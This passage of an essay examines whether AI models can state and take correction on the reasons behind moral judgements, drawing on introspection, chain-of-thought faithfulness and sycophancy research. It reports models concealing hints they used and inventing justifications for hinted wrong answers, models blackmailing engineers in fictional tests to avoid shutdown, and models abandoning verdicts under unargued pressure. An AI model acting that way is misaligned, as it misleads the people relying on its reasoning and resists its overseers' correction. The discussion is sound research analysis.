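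A more practical argument for giving reasons is that they make mistakes easier to find. Suppose two judges decide equally many cases correctly, but one writes out her reasons and the other announces only who won. If the first judge relied on a law that parliament had repealed, the losing side can find the mistake by reading her opinion. An appeal court might have to rehear the whole case to find the same mistake in the second judge's decision. Delphi resembled the second judge, since it gave a verdict and at most a short phrase.

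Others think that good people often have no reasons to give. In the Dreyfus brothers' account, an expert responds directly to a situation, so any reason she offers later may be a reconstruction. The British philosopher Bernard Williams's well-known example is a man who can save only one of two drowning people and saves his wife. Williams wrote that the man would have had "one thought too many" if he first had to satisfy himself that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations. The example shows that a good person needn't always consult a justification before acting, but it doesn't show that the man could have nothing to say to the other person's family.

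Much of this disagreement comes from using "reason" to mean two things. A *justifying* reason supports a decision, whether or not anyone had it in mind at the time. A *motivating* reason is what led the person to decide. Suppose the clinician told the man because she was running late and wanted to get it over with, and only afterwards remembered that he had asked to know. His request still justifies what she did, and the daughter can still dispute that justification. But his request is a poor guide to how the clinician will treat the next patient, who may not want to know.

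Being able to justify a decision therefore seems to be part of competence wherever other people are entitled to object, as patients and their families are. It is closer to optional in ordinary kindness, where people seldom ask for an explanation. Knowing one's own motives is another ability, and it matters most to someone who has to predict what a person or machine will do next.

### How well people explain themselves

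People are not very good at identifying their own motives. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), whose title reverses Polanyi's slogan, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Of the shoppers, 40 per cent chose the pair furthest to the right and only 12 per cent the pair furthest to the left. When asked why, shoppers cited qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone asked directly about it denied that it had made any difference.

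Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker might. In several of their experiments, people who had only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as people who had been in it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks, who reviewed such research in 2014, thought Nisbett and Wilson had asked the shoppers about the wrong cause. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and come to prefer the last one. Position would then have affected which pair looked best, and a shopper who said she chose the best-looking pair would have given a true but incomplete explanation.

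People do better when they weigh several features against one another. Psychologists can estimate from someone's choices how much weight they give to, say, the price and size of a flat, and then ask that person to state the weights. The best result so far, from a 2025 study by Adam Morris and colleagues, is a correlation of about 0.8 between the stated and estimated weights. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be none. Other studies have found much less agreement.

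The best-known evidence about moral reasons comes from a 2000 study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues. They told 30 students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students called this wrong and gave reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child or of emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many students gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that moral reasoning mostly defends verdicts people have already reached by intuition.

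Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) objected that many people don't believe the story. Someone who thinks Julie and Mark ran a serious risk of harm still has a reason, even if an interviewer insists that no harm occurred. After allowing for such doubts, Royzman and his colleagues found very little dumbfounding. Cillian McHugh and colleagues did find it in 2017, but the amount depended on the measure. More people fell back on statements like "it's just wrong" than admitted they had no reason. Such statements sound like reasons but add nothing to the verdict.

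So people can usually say something relevant in defence of a moral judgement, but what they say may not be what moved them. It would be unfair to reject a machine for failing a test of self-knowledge that most people fail. A system that advises a million patients could still be held to a higher standard than one doctor, because its mistakes will be repeated far more often. But that would be a demand for unusual reliability, and it would not show that the machine lacked something people have.

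### Models that describe what they learned from examples

Autor remarked in 2022 that computers now acquire tacit knowledge but almost never convey it explicitly. This is easier to test with language models than with image classifiers, because we can ask them to explain their judgements. The interesting cases are those where the answer was not in the training examples.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes such an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of statements, each giving the distance between a known city and a mystery city identified only by a code such as "City 50337". One statement gave the distance to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the mystery city. When the researchers then asked the model to name the mystery city, it was right 56 per cent of the time on average across several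 cities, including Paris and Tokyo.

The same researchers trained the model on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions. From examples such as 19 giving 6, it could often write a correct definition in code, here dividing by three and rounding down. It did worse with more complicated functions, and much worse when each example came from one of two functions with no label to show which. It also did worse when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them, which makes it unlikely that the trained model had memorised the examples and worked out the answer only when asked.

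These examples concern facts about the world, whereas a clinician has to explain her own judgements. Jan Betley and colleagues studied a closer case in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices. The examples never used a word like "risky", but the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model they trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

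Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more detail. They invented 100 choosers named after well-known characters, each of whom chose between two options that differed on five attributes. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats. For each chooser, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. If Macbeth's weights were +70 for natural light and −40 for quiet, and we ignore the other three, a flat that scored 0.9 for light and 0.8 for quiet would be worth 63 − 32 = 31 to him. A darker, noisier flat that scored 0.6 and 0.1 would be worth 42 − 4 = 38, so he would choose it.

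The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples showed only the options and the choice, not the weights. They then estimated from new choices which weights the models were using, and in separate conversations asked the models to state the weights. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The models could not have worked out the weights from common sense, since Macbeth, for example, was as likely to hate natural light as to love it. The original models, which had not seen the examples, gave answers that were almost unrelated to the weights.

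A correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the estimated ones. But Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct statements of the weights for half the characters, and the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75, close to the best result for people. The training also helped with preferences the researchers had not given the models. When GPT-4o chose for characters it had never seen in training, the correlation between its stated and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

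None of this shows that the models introspect. Plunkett and colleagues leave that question open, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains why it is hard to settle. Fine-tuning may have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences, and the model may be retrieving that description without monitoring how it makes a choice. People do this too. A man may call himself a cautious driver because he decided years ago that he was one. His description may be true, but it may not change if his driving does.

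Models seem able to learn to do something without learning to describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports on models of several sizes that researchers trained on the choices of characters with random preferences. Even small models soon made the right choices, but the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters scored below zero for the faithfulness of their reports, and only one with 32 billion came to describe its preferences well. By a late stage of training, that model's score for making choices had risen modestly, to 0.92, while its score for faithful reports had risen sharply, to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The earlier and later versions of the model also responded differently when the researchers disabled parts of the network layer by layer. The researchers suggest that a preference has to move to the right place in the network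 before the model can report it.

For much of its training, this model could do more than it could tell. A wider range of skills might produce the same gap, because the ability to describe one learned behaviour doesn't guarantee the ability to describe another. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that this ability was easy to produce but specific to each task. Adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all the effect of one such fine-tuning, and a habit that simple may be unusually easy to describe.

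The design of all these experiments limits what they can show. The researchers began with something they could state, such as a city, a function or five weights, and hid it in the examples. This let them check the model's answer, but it also meant that a short correct answer existed. Nobody has such an answer for how a good clinician judges when a frightened patient has heard enough. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a system trained on examples can never state what it has learned, but they do not show whether ethical know-how could be stated at all.

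### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model that can describe its general habits may still describe incorrectly what led it to a particular answer. Researchers can study this with *reasoning models*, which write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer.

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether models disclose the hints they use. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and others put the answer in what looked like hidden data about the question. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it,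 so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The researchers also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. One medical question was about what increases the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long explanation of why fish was correct and never mentioned the hint.

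Anthropic acknowledged that the questions were artificial and that the models could probably have answered them without writing out any steps. A harder problem might force a model to write out more of its real reasoning.

Later studies found higher figures, but they also show that the results depend heavily on the method of counting. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 openly available models and found 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the working but not in the answer that a user would normally read. In another 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither, so the answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases. The share of cases that mentioned the hint only in the working ranged from 19.6 per cent for one model to 94.7 per cent for another.

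Searching for words is a crude method, because a model can mention the professor in its working without admitting that his opinion decided the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared two ways of judging whether models had acknowledged a hint. The overall rate of acknowledgement was 69.7 per cent when a language model acted as judge, and 82.6 per cent under a method based partly on matching words. For hints in which somebody expressed an opinion about the answer, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. It would therefore be rash to conclude from these figures that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026.

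Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written steps can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the hint may act by changing those steps. In one of its examples, a model that had received a hint began to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear. The steps it wrote from this reading did lead to the hinted answer, although the hint explains why the model took them.

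Newell and Shanks made a similar point in defence of the shoppers, and it fairly answers the charge that the written working plays no part in producing the answer. It is less help to someone who has to rely on that answer. Suppose a note in the man's file says that the senior consultant dislikes giving patients bad news, and a model advises the clinician not to tell him, giving as its reason that his daughter knows him best. The clinician can assess that reason on its merits, but she would also want to know that the model would have found a reason for telling him if the consultant had held the opposite view.

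No one has given people exactly this test, so the models' percentages can't be compared directly with human results. The stocking experiment suggests that people would not do very well either. A clinician who had just heard the consultant's opinion might also find the daughter more convincing, and sincerely deny that the opinion had influenced them.

A good justification would be worth having even from a system whose motives are uncertain. MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, scores moral reasoning by the quality of the justification. It contains 1,000 situations, each with a list of things that experts think good reasoning should include or avoid, with over 23,000 items in total. A model earns marks for identifying the considerations that matter and weighing them against one another, so two models can reach the same verdict and get different scores. Chiu and colleagues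 found that models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their MoReBench scores.

This is closer to what the daughter needs than a count of correct verdicts. The tests with hints are still needed, though, because MoReBench scores what the reasoning contains, not whether it produced the recommendation. A model could mention every consideration on the list and still have followed the consultant.

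### What the maths tutors had not said

A model might also state the reasons behind someone else's skill. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. An earlier team had collected 700 short exchanges in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. It had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to mistakes and turned their answers into a three-step procedure: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify its purpose.

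Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking questions that lead the pupil to see the mistake, and encouraging another attempt. The researchers then recruited people with no experience tutoring mathematics and gave each group different guidance. Each person wrote replies to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how much higher the experts' replies to the same mistakes scored on average.

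| Guidance that the novices received | Experts' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the exchanges | 0.48 |
| Three steps that GPT-4o drew from the exchanges | 0.46 |
| Eight steps that GPT-4o drew from the exchanges | −0.09 |

Novices who read the eight steps scored about as well as the experts, and half a point better than those who read the experts' own account. In a separate test, GPT-4o also wrote better replies when given guidance like the eight steps than when given the experts' account. Cho and colleagues take this as new support for Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell, and as a sign that language models can help put such knowledge into words.

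The result is real but narrower than the title suggests. About four-fifths of the novices' gain over the experts' account was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gain may come from the instruction in the eight steps to *begin* by acknowledging the pupil's effort, since about 60 per cent of that group's replies opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' procedure, encouragement is one item in two long menus of options. An account with so many menus may be useful for classifying what tutors do, but it is a poor set of instructions for a beginner. The version that GPT-4o had to fit into three steps also lost its advantage, although it came from the same exchanges. Each group also read only one text, so a lucky phrase in one text could have affected the comparison.

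The missing advice was not especially hard to put into words, either. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general tips for tutors from two university websites, its replies scored about as well overall as when it used the steps it had extracted from the exchanges. The tips did slightly better on caring, but the extracted steps did clearly better on usefulness, which suggests that the model had also found something specific to mathematics. GPT-4o did the scoring, which weakens the usefulness result, because eight experienced tutors who rated a sample of replies agreed with it fairly well about caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well about usefulness (0.54). Other recent models gave broadly similar results, but an older, weaker one extracted steps that were worse than the experts' own.

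The study suggests that "cannot tell" is a weaker claim than the tacit knowledge objection needs. If the four experts told their interviewers to start with a kind word, the advice did not make it into the procedure, but a model given experts' writing could state it in one sentence. In Collins's terms, this was probably relational knowledge, which is tacit for no deep reason. The experts may have thought it too obvious to mention, or the interviewers may not have thought it worth a separate step. A record of what experts do can thus yield statements that an interview misses, and anyone can read and dispute them. The clinician's colleagues might learn from such a summary of their own conversations with patients, though parts of it might embarrass them.

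Cheng holds that the most valuable part of a skill can never be written down in this way. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, and so on. Cheng argues that because each quantity varies continuously and depends on all the others, no set of separate rules, however long, could capture the skill.

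But something can be put into words even if its parts continuously depend on one another. The planets all pull on one another continuously, and Newton's law of gravitation describes this in one line. Cheng may still be right that no description of Cook Ding's skill would be both complete and short enough for an apprentice to use. The tutors' eight steps are short enough to use but far from complete. They include asking a question that leads the child to notice the mistake, but a novice still has to think of the question.

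## Taking correction

A junior doctor tells a woman that her cancer has spread, and afterwards a senior colleague takes him aside. If the colleague says only "that was the wrong answer", he has to guess why. Perhaps he should have waited for the woman's husband, or let somebody older tell her. If the colleague adds "because the patient had asked not to be told", he knows which fact he should have acted on.

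A good apprentice accepts that his verdict was wrong and understands why. He applies the lesson to similar cases, such as a young man with a different disease who has also asked not to know, but doesn't start hiding diagnoses from patients who want to hear them. He also resists bad objections, such as a manager's complaint that it would be quicker to tell everybody. But he should listen if someone points out that a patient who asked not to know is about to choose between two operations and can't choose sensibly without the diagnosis.

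Suppose four yes-or-no features describe each case: whether the patient asked not to be told, whether she is over seventy, whether a relative is present, and whether treatment could still help. The verdict alone settles one of the 16 possible cases. The reason settles all eight in which the patient asked not to be told, unless something else outweighs her request. The junior doctor can also tell from the reason not to draw any conclusion about the other eight.

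### What each kind of correction conveys

Changing a label is the simplest way to correct a trained model, but the new label doesn't include a reason for the correction. Suppose a training set contains 50 cases that look the same to the model, all labelled "tell the patient", and an engineer changes one label to "do not tell". The loss is now lowest when the model gives "do not tell" a probability of 1 in 50, or 2 per cent, so the model will still recommend telling the patient. The engineer could change all 50 labels, but would first have to decide which cases were alike, so the engineer would have done the reflecting instead of the model, as with Guarini's classifier. Fine-tuning on the new label alone might work, but narrow fine-tuning can have broad side effects.

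A human preference between two answers carries no reason either. The second model that engineers train to predict raters' choices usually gives each answer a score, *s*, and puts the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A is 73 per cent. A rater may have chosen A because it respected the woman's request, but if A was also warmer and longer, the choice counts in favour of warmth and length too. Many comparisons can separate these features if some pairs differ in only one of them. Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, and training on those preferences then teaches the model to agree.

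A user can include a reason when correcting a language model. If the user types "she had asked not to be told", the model can use that fact in its next answer. The model's parameters stay the same, so the correction lasts only while those words remain in its input. To preserve it, a developer can save a note for later conversations or add the exchange to the training data. But users can type bad objections as easily as good ones, and the model has to distinguish them by their content.

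Developers can also write down a principle, sometimes with a reason for it, and use it in training. If they use the principle only to pick the better of two answers, the model gets one more preference to learn from but not the reason behind it. The model can learn to produce the explanation too if the training text says why the principle matters, and it may learn to act on that explanation.

### Kambhampati's new employee

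In *Polanyi's Revenge*, a February 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained that AI researchers had become too fond of having systems learn everything from examples. He accepted that learning was the right approach to recognising faces, because nobody can write down how to do it. He objected to it where people have explicit knowledge and are willing to share it. One group had trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple and well-known rules. Kambhampati had also heard of companies turning their standard operating procedures into data so that a system could learn the procedures from the data.

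Kambhampati compares a system that learns only from examples to a new employee who refuses all advice about the company's procedures and insists on working them out by observation. The employee might discover habits that the manual leaves out, but would be very inefficient. Advice also helps to correct mistakes. He mentions an approved program for detecting melanoma that gave wrong answers when a surgeon had drawn on the skin beside a harmless mole. A doctor could tell a student to ignore the ink, but cannot give that instruction to a program that takes only images.

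The employee chooses to ignore advice, but these programs can't receive it because engineers built them that way. The complaint is therefore about the engineers, and it is fair. It also applies to ethics, because much of what people know about good conduct is explicit. A hospital can write down that patients may decline to hear a diagnosis, and it would be perverse to make a program infer this from thousands of cases.

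Kambhampati considered the reply that human brains are neural too, yet people learned to share explicit knowledge, so systems based purely on learning might eventually do the same. "Perhaps", he wrote, but he thought they were a long way from it. Large language models have since made much of that progress. They learned to use written instructions largely from examples of text, so a system trained this way can now be advised, though how well it takes the advice is a separate question.

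### The return of written principles

Developers soon went back to telling models things explicitly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model use written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to choose between pairs of answers. They trained the model on the revisions and choices. A typical principle was to choose the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026). The final model learned these principles mainly from examples of answers that fitted them. Kambhampati had objected to this sort of indirect approach when companies converted their procedures into data.

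In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced a more direct method called *deliberative alignment*. They put written safety policies in a model's prompt, collected its reasoning and answers, and trained a model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policies in the prompt. The trained model could then recall the policies and reason from them.

Researchers at Anthropic have since proposed adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the written specification for its behaviour. They argue that demonstrations don't fully specify how the model should generalise, especially when the principles it has to learn are complex. The documents are meant to teach the principles and the reasons for them, and the demonstrations that follow teach the model to act on them.

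Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to The Decoder, the previous one was basically a list of separate principles. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the new one as an 84-page document that discusses the rationale for its values. Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to generate training data and rank responses.

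In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules, and they try to explain the rules they keep. They want the model to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself and to act well where the rules fail. They use "good values" to mean real care for people combined with "practical wisdom", which is close to McDowell's account of virtue.

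Askell and colleagues also have a practical reason for explaining rules. They fear that if developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even where this would not help, the model will learn something broader, that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. Training on an unexplained rule gives the model a narrow set of examples, and it may generalise from them in a way nobody wanted.

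The constitution keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very costly, where judgement may be unreliable, or where people would have an incentive to try to change the model's mind. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, which should hold even when someone has convinced the model that ethics requires breaking them. This protects the model against clever bad arguments, but it also blocks good ones. Corrections on these matters have to come from Anthropic's revisions, not from users.

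Some evidence suggests that explanations help. In 2025, Anthropic found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on this problem. According to Anthropic's summary, training on prompts very similar to the test reduced the blackmail but did not improve behaviour in a separate assessment. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and the best methods taught the model to explain the reasons for it. These results come from a company testing its own training, and one of them complicates the case for explanation. Fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, and a story is closer to an example than to a stated reason.

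### What the return means for Autor's reply

Autor argues that learning from examples spares engineers from stating what people know, but a developer that writes 84 pages of values and explanations has stated a great deal. This casts doubt on the third premise, that a learner can infer from the record what the performers rely on. If demonstrations don't settle which lesson is intended, and developers have to write it down, then the learner could not have inferred it from the record alone.

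This doesn't revive the tacit knowledge objection, though. The objection depended on the assumption that a machine needs rules it can apply mechanically, and "care about the person you are talking to" isn't such a rule. A rule-based program couldn't have used it, but a language model can, because pretraining gave it millions of examples of how people use the word "care". Learning from examples thus supplied the tacit understanding that Polanyi thought every explicit statement needs, or something that partly serves the same purpose. Autor's reply is a better explanation of how a machine can interpret a moral principle than of how a machine could learn from verdicts which principle to follow.

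Autor's reply relies on records of people's judgements and performances. An explanation of why patients may decline to hear a diagnosis is neither, though someone might count it as another example because it is also text for the model to predict. Somebody had to put the explanation into words, so this method can teach only the reasons that people are able to state.

### Verdicts that change without a reason

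People can now object to a model in words, so researchers can test which objections change the model's answers. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift towards a user's view when the user has given no good reason to. An apprentice with this fault would accept both the senior colleague's correction and the manager's complaint.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked 11 models to judge the act in each of 240 short accounts of everyday moral situations as wrong or acceptable. They then added one line from the user and asked for the verdict again. They also ran an otherwise identical control without the line, so that they could subtract the changes a model would have made anyway. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict with varying confidence, and others disputed the answer without asserting any verdict. The table gives the increase in changed verdicts, in percentage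 points, for one line of each kind.

| Model | After a fairly confident opposite opinion | After a mildly worded challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Neither the opinion nor the challenge contained an argument. The models that changed their answers most after an opinion were often not the ones that changed them most after a challenge, so a single sycophancy score would be misleading. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers at all. That is the right response to an objection without an argument, but the experiment with moral cases never included a good objection, so a model that ignored every objection would have done equally well.

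Models yielded much more often when they had no settled view. On the ten accounts where Sonnet 5's repeated answers had been most divided, the opinion raised its rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 percentage points. The increase was 17.5 points on accounts where all its earlier answers had agreed. An undecided person may reasonably give some weight to what somebody else thinks, but 91.7 points is far too large a shift in response to one unexplained opinion from a stranger.

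Huang and Zhang tested whether a model holds to its verdict better when its reasons are in the transcript. They planted either the verdict alone or the verdict with the model's own rationale. Averaged over nine models, the rationale reduced yielding to a contrary opinion by only 3.1 points. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, provided much of the same protection, so for most of these models the content of the reasons did little to stop them from changing their verdict.

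The researchers also used arithmetic problems, where a change of answer is either a correction or a mistake. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new working. Counting changed answers would not distinguish the two models. Moral cases have no such check, so we have to judge whether a change was a correction by the quality of the reason for it.

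### Experts, majorities and allies

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models accept good corrections more readily than bad ones. They gave nine models two-option questions, some factual and some moral, and then told the models, without explanation, that experts or most people favoured one of the options. On the factual questions, pressure towards the other option changed 40.2 per cent of the models' wrong answers and 31.8 per cent of their right ones. On the moral questions, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 per cent.

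The moral result is weaker than it looks. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A model whose answers are unrelated to the labels can hardly be expected to yield more to pressure towards them than to pressure away from them. The labels came from ETHICS, a collection that Delphi's makers also used. Its situations are meant to be clear-cut, so something may have gone wrong when the researchers turned them into two-option questions. Still, a bare appeal to experts or a majority changed over a third of the moral answers, although the share ranged from about one in nine for Llama 3.1 70B to about two in three for GPT-4o mini.

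Kim and Flanigan also tried two remedies. Asking the models to reason first raised both moral rates to about 51 per cent. The researchers examined written reasoning from moral cases where a model had given way. In most of it, the pressure had already entered the reasoning, so the model had not written down a sound conclusion and then abandoned it. Telling the models to judge independently of other people's opinions lowered both rates to about 17 per cent, but it made them resist helpful and harmful pressure almost equally.

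*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) varied the source of the pressure. Eight models rated 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7 and were then shown a different rating. GPT-4o adopted the new rating in 91 per cent of cases when it was presented as the model's own previous answer, in 44 per cent when it was presented as the user's, and in 17 per cent when it was presented as another AI's. Newer models were much less susceptible. GPT-5.4, for instance, adopted a rating presented as its own previous answer in only 12 per cent of cases.

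In another of their experiments, a model discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself instructed to argue for particular ratings. When all three opposed it, the two less capable models lost confidence in their original rating in 91.5 per cent of trials, and the more capable ones in 41.5 per cent. With a single ally, the more capable models usually held their position. The models also moved more readily towards ratings close to their own, even after the researchers allowed for how persuasive the arguments were.

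Wang and Koch conclude that models respond to closeness, ownership and headcount, none of which is evidence. This is slightly too strict, because if three doctors reach the same view independently, their agreement is some evidence for it, and a view very far from a careful judgement may be more likely to be mistaken. But three copies of one model arguing for ratings that a researcher assigned are not independent, and calling an answer "yours" gives no reason to keep it. The experiments did not compare good and bad arguments for the same rating, so they can't show how much the strength of a reason matters.

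Sometimes a model becomes more agreeable without any pressure from the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent verdicts on people's accounts of personal conflicts with the same models' replies to those people. The replies were systematically more agreeable than the verdicts or avoided taking a side. A tactful doctor may also soften what she says to a patient without changing her opinion. This becomes a problem when the patient needs her opinion to make a decision and the softened reply leaves it out.

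### Whether better arguers take correction better

If models yield because they argue badly, training them to argue better should help. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this idea with a small Google model. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that the two duties in each, as encoded, could not both be satisfied. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and compared every pair, and training rewarded the arguments that won. Its comparisons agreed with people's fairly well, especially when people strongly preferred one argument.

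The model became more decisive after training. On difficult dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of cases before training and 6.6 per cent after. But when each party to a conflict told the story in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling it about as often as before. This rate, called *moral sycophancy*, hardly changed, going from 45.3 to 44.0 per cent. The model accepted users' framing of their problems slightly more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. It wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. For this model, winning arguments was a different skill from judging other people's, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues studied only one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

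Sycophancy also begins earlier than preference training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 versions of 30 openly available models, saved at different points in training. In most cases the models already yielded to users' opinions before the stages that turn them into assistants, and those stages then increased or reduced how much they yielded. Later training did determine which cases a model yielded on, and models built from the same base yielded on different ones. In one test case, the speaker had put peanuts in a friend's cookies *because* the friend was deathly allergic to them. A user's opposing opinion raised the probability that the model Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict on this case from 12 to 94 per cent.

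This makes sycophancy harder to correct. A developer who trained away the mistake about the peanuts would learn little about which other verdicts the model would abandon. A low average failure rate might also hide a few terrible failures. A good apprentice who learned why to hold firm about the peanuts would also hold firm about a friend who can't swim.

### Testing for good reasons

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that researchers have tested how irrelevant influences affect models' moral judgement more thoroughly than they have tested the effect of good reasons. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional pictures or stories with no bearing on the case could shift models' judgements by over 30 per cent, even in unambiguous situations. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*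 (2026), induced emotion reversed up to 20 per cent of verdicts, and the effects were smaller in more capable models.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, and the lists stayed largely the same when the researchers changed irrelevant details. These findings are compatible, because a model might reliably identify the right considerations and still weigh them differently after an irrelevant story. If so, a correction that names a seemingly overlooked fact would often repeat something the model had already listed, and the difficulty would be getting it to give that fact enough weight.

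A proper test of correction would start with advice that is wrong for a reason the tester can state. For example, a model might recommend telling the woman her diagnosis although her notes record that she asked not to know. In separate conversations, the tester could mention her request, insist without explanation that the advice is wrong, or object that saying nothing would save time. The model should change its advice only when the tester mentions her request. The tester could then present the young man, who also asked not to know, and a patient who asked to hear everything. The model should advise against telling him but still recommend telling the other patient. If the model changed its advice in 80 per cent of cases after the good reason but also in 75 per cent after either of the other objections, it would be changing its advice mostly because someone objected.

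According to *SWAY* (2026), earlier research on factual and medical questions found that rebuttals with citations were the most effective at making models concede. A genuine citation is a good reason to reconsider a medical answer, but an invented one looks much the same in a conversation, and a model that can't look it up may have to judge it by how plausible it seems.

### People give way too

One reply is that people also change their moral verdicts under pressure. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors gave the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. People were much more independent when they had one ally, as were the more capable models. Other psychologists have found that irrelevant conditions, such as background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls, can affect people's moral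 judgements.

People also change their moral judgements after reading counterarguments from a language model. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested this with two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, pulling a switch diverts it to kill one person instead, and in the other, pushing a man off a footbridge stops it. After reading the counterargument, 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgement about the switch and 37 per cent about the footbridge. Some of these reversals may have been sensible, since the participants had at least received an argument. People also ignore good arguments, and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoned persuasion often fails to change moral positions when it has no emotional appeal.

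The reply answers the claim that sycophancy separates machines from people. It helps less in deciding whether a model has ethical know-how, because a person who drops a sound moral judgement whenever somebody disagrees also lacks part of that know-how. We would not call the junior doctor a good apprentice if he gave in to the manager, even if many of his colleagues would have done the same.

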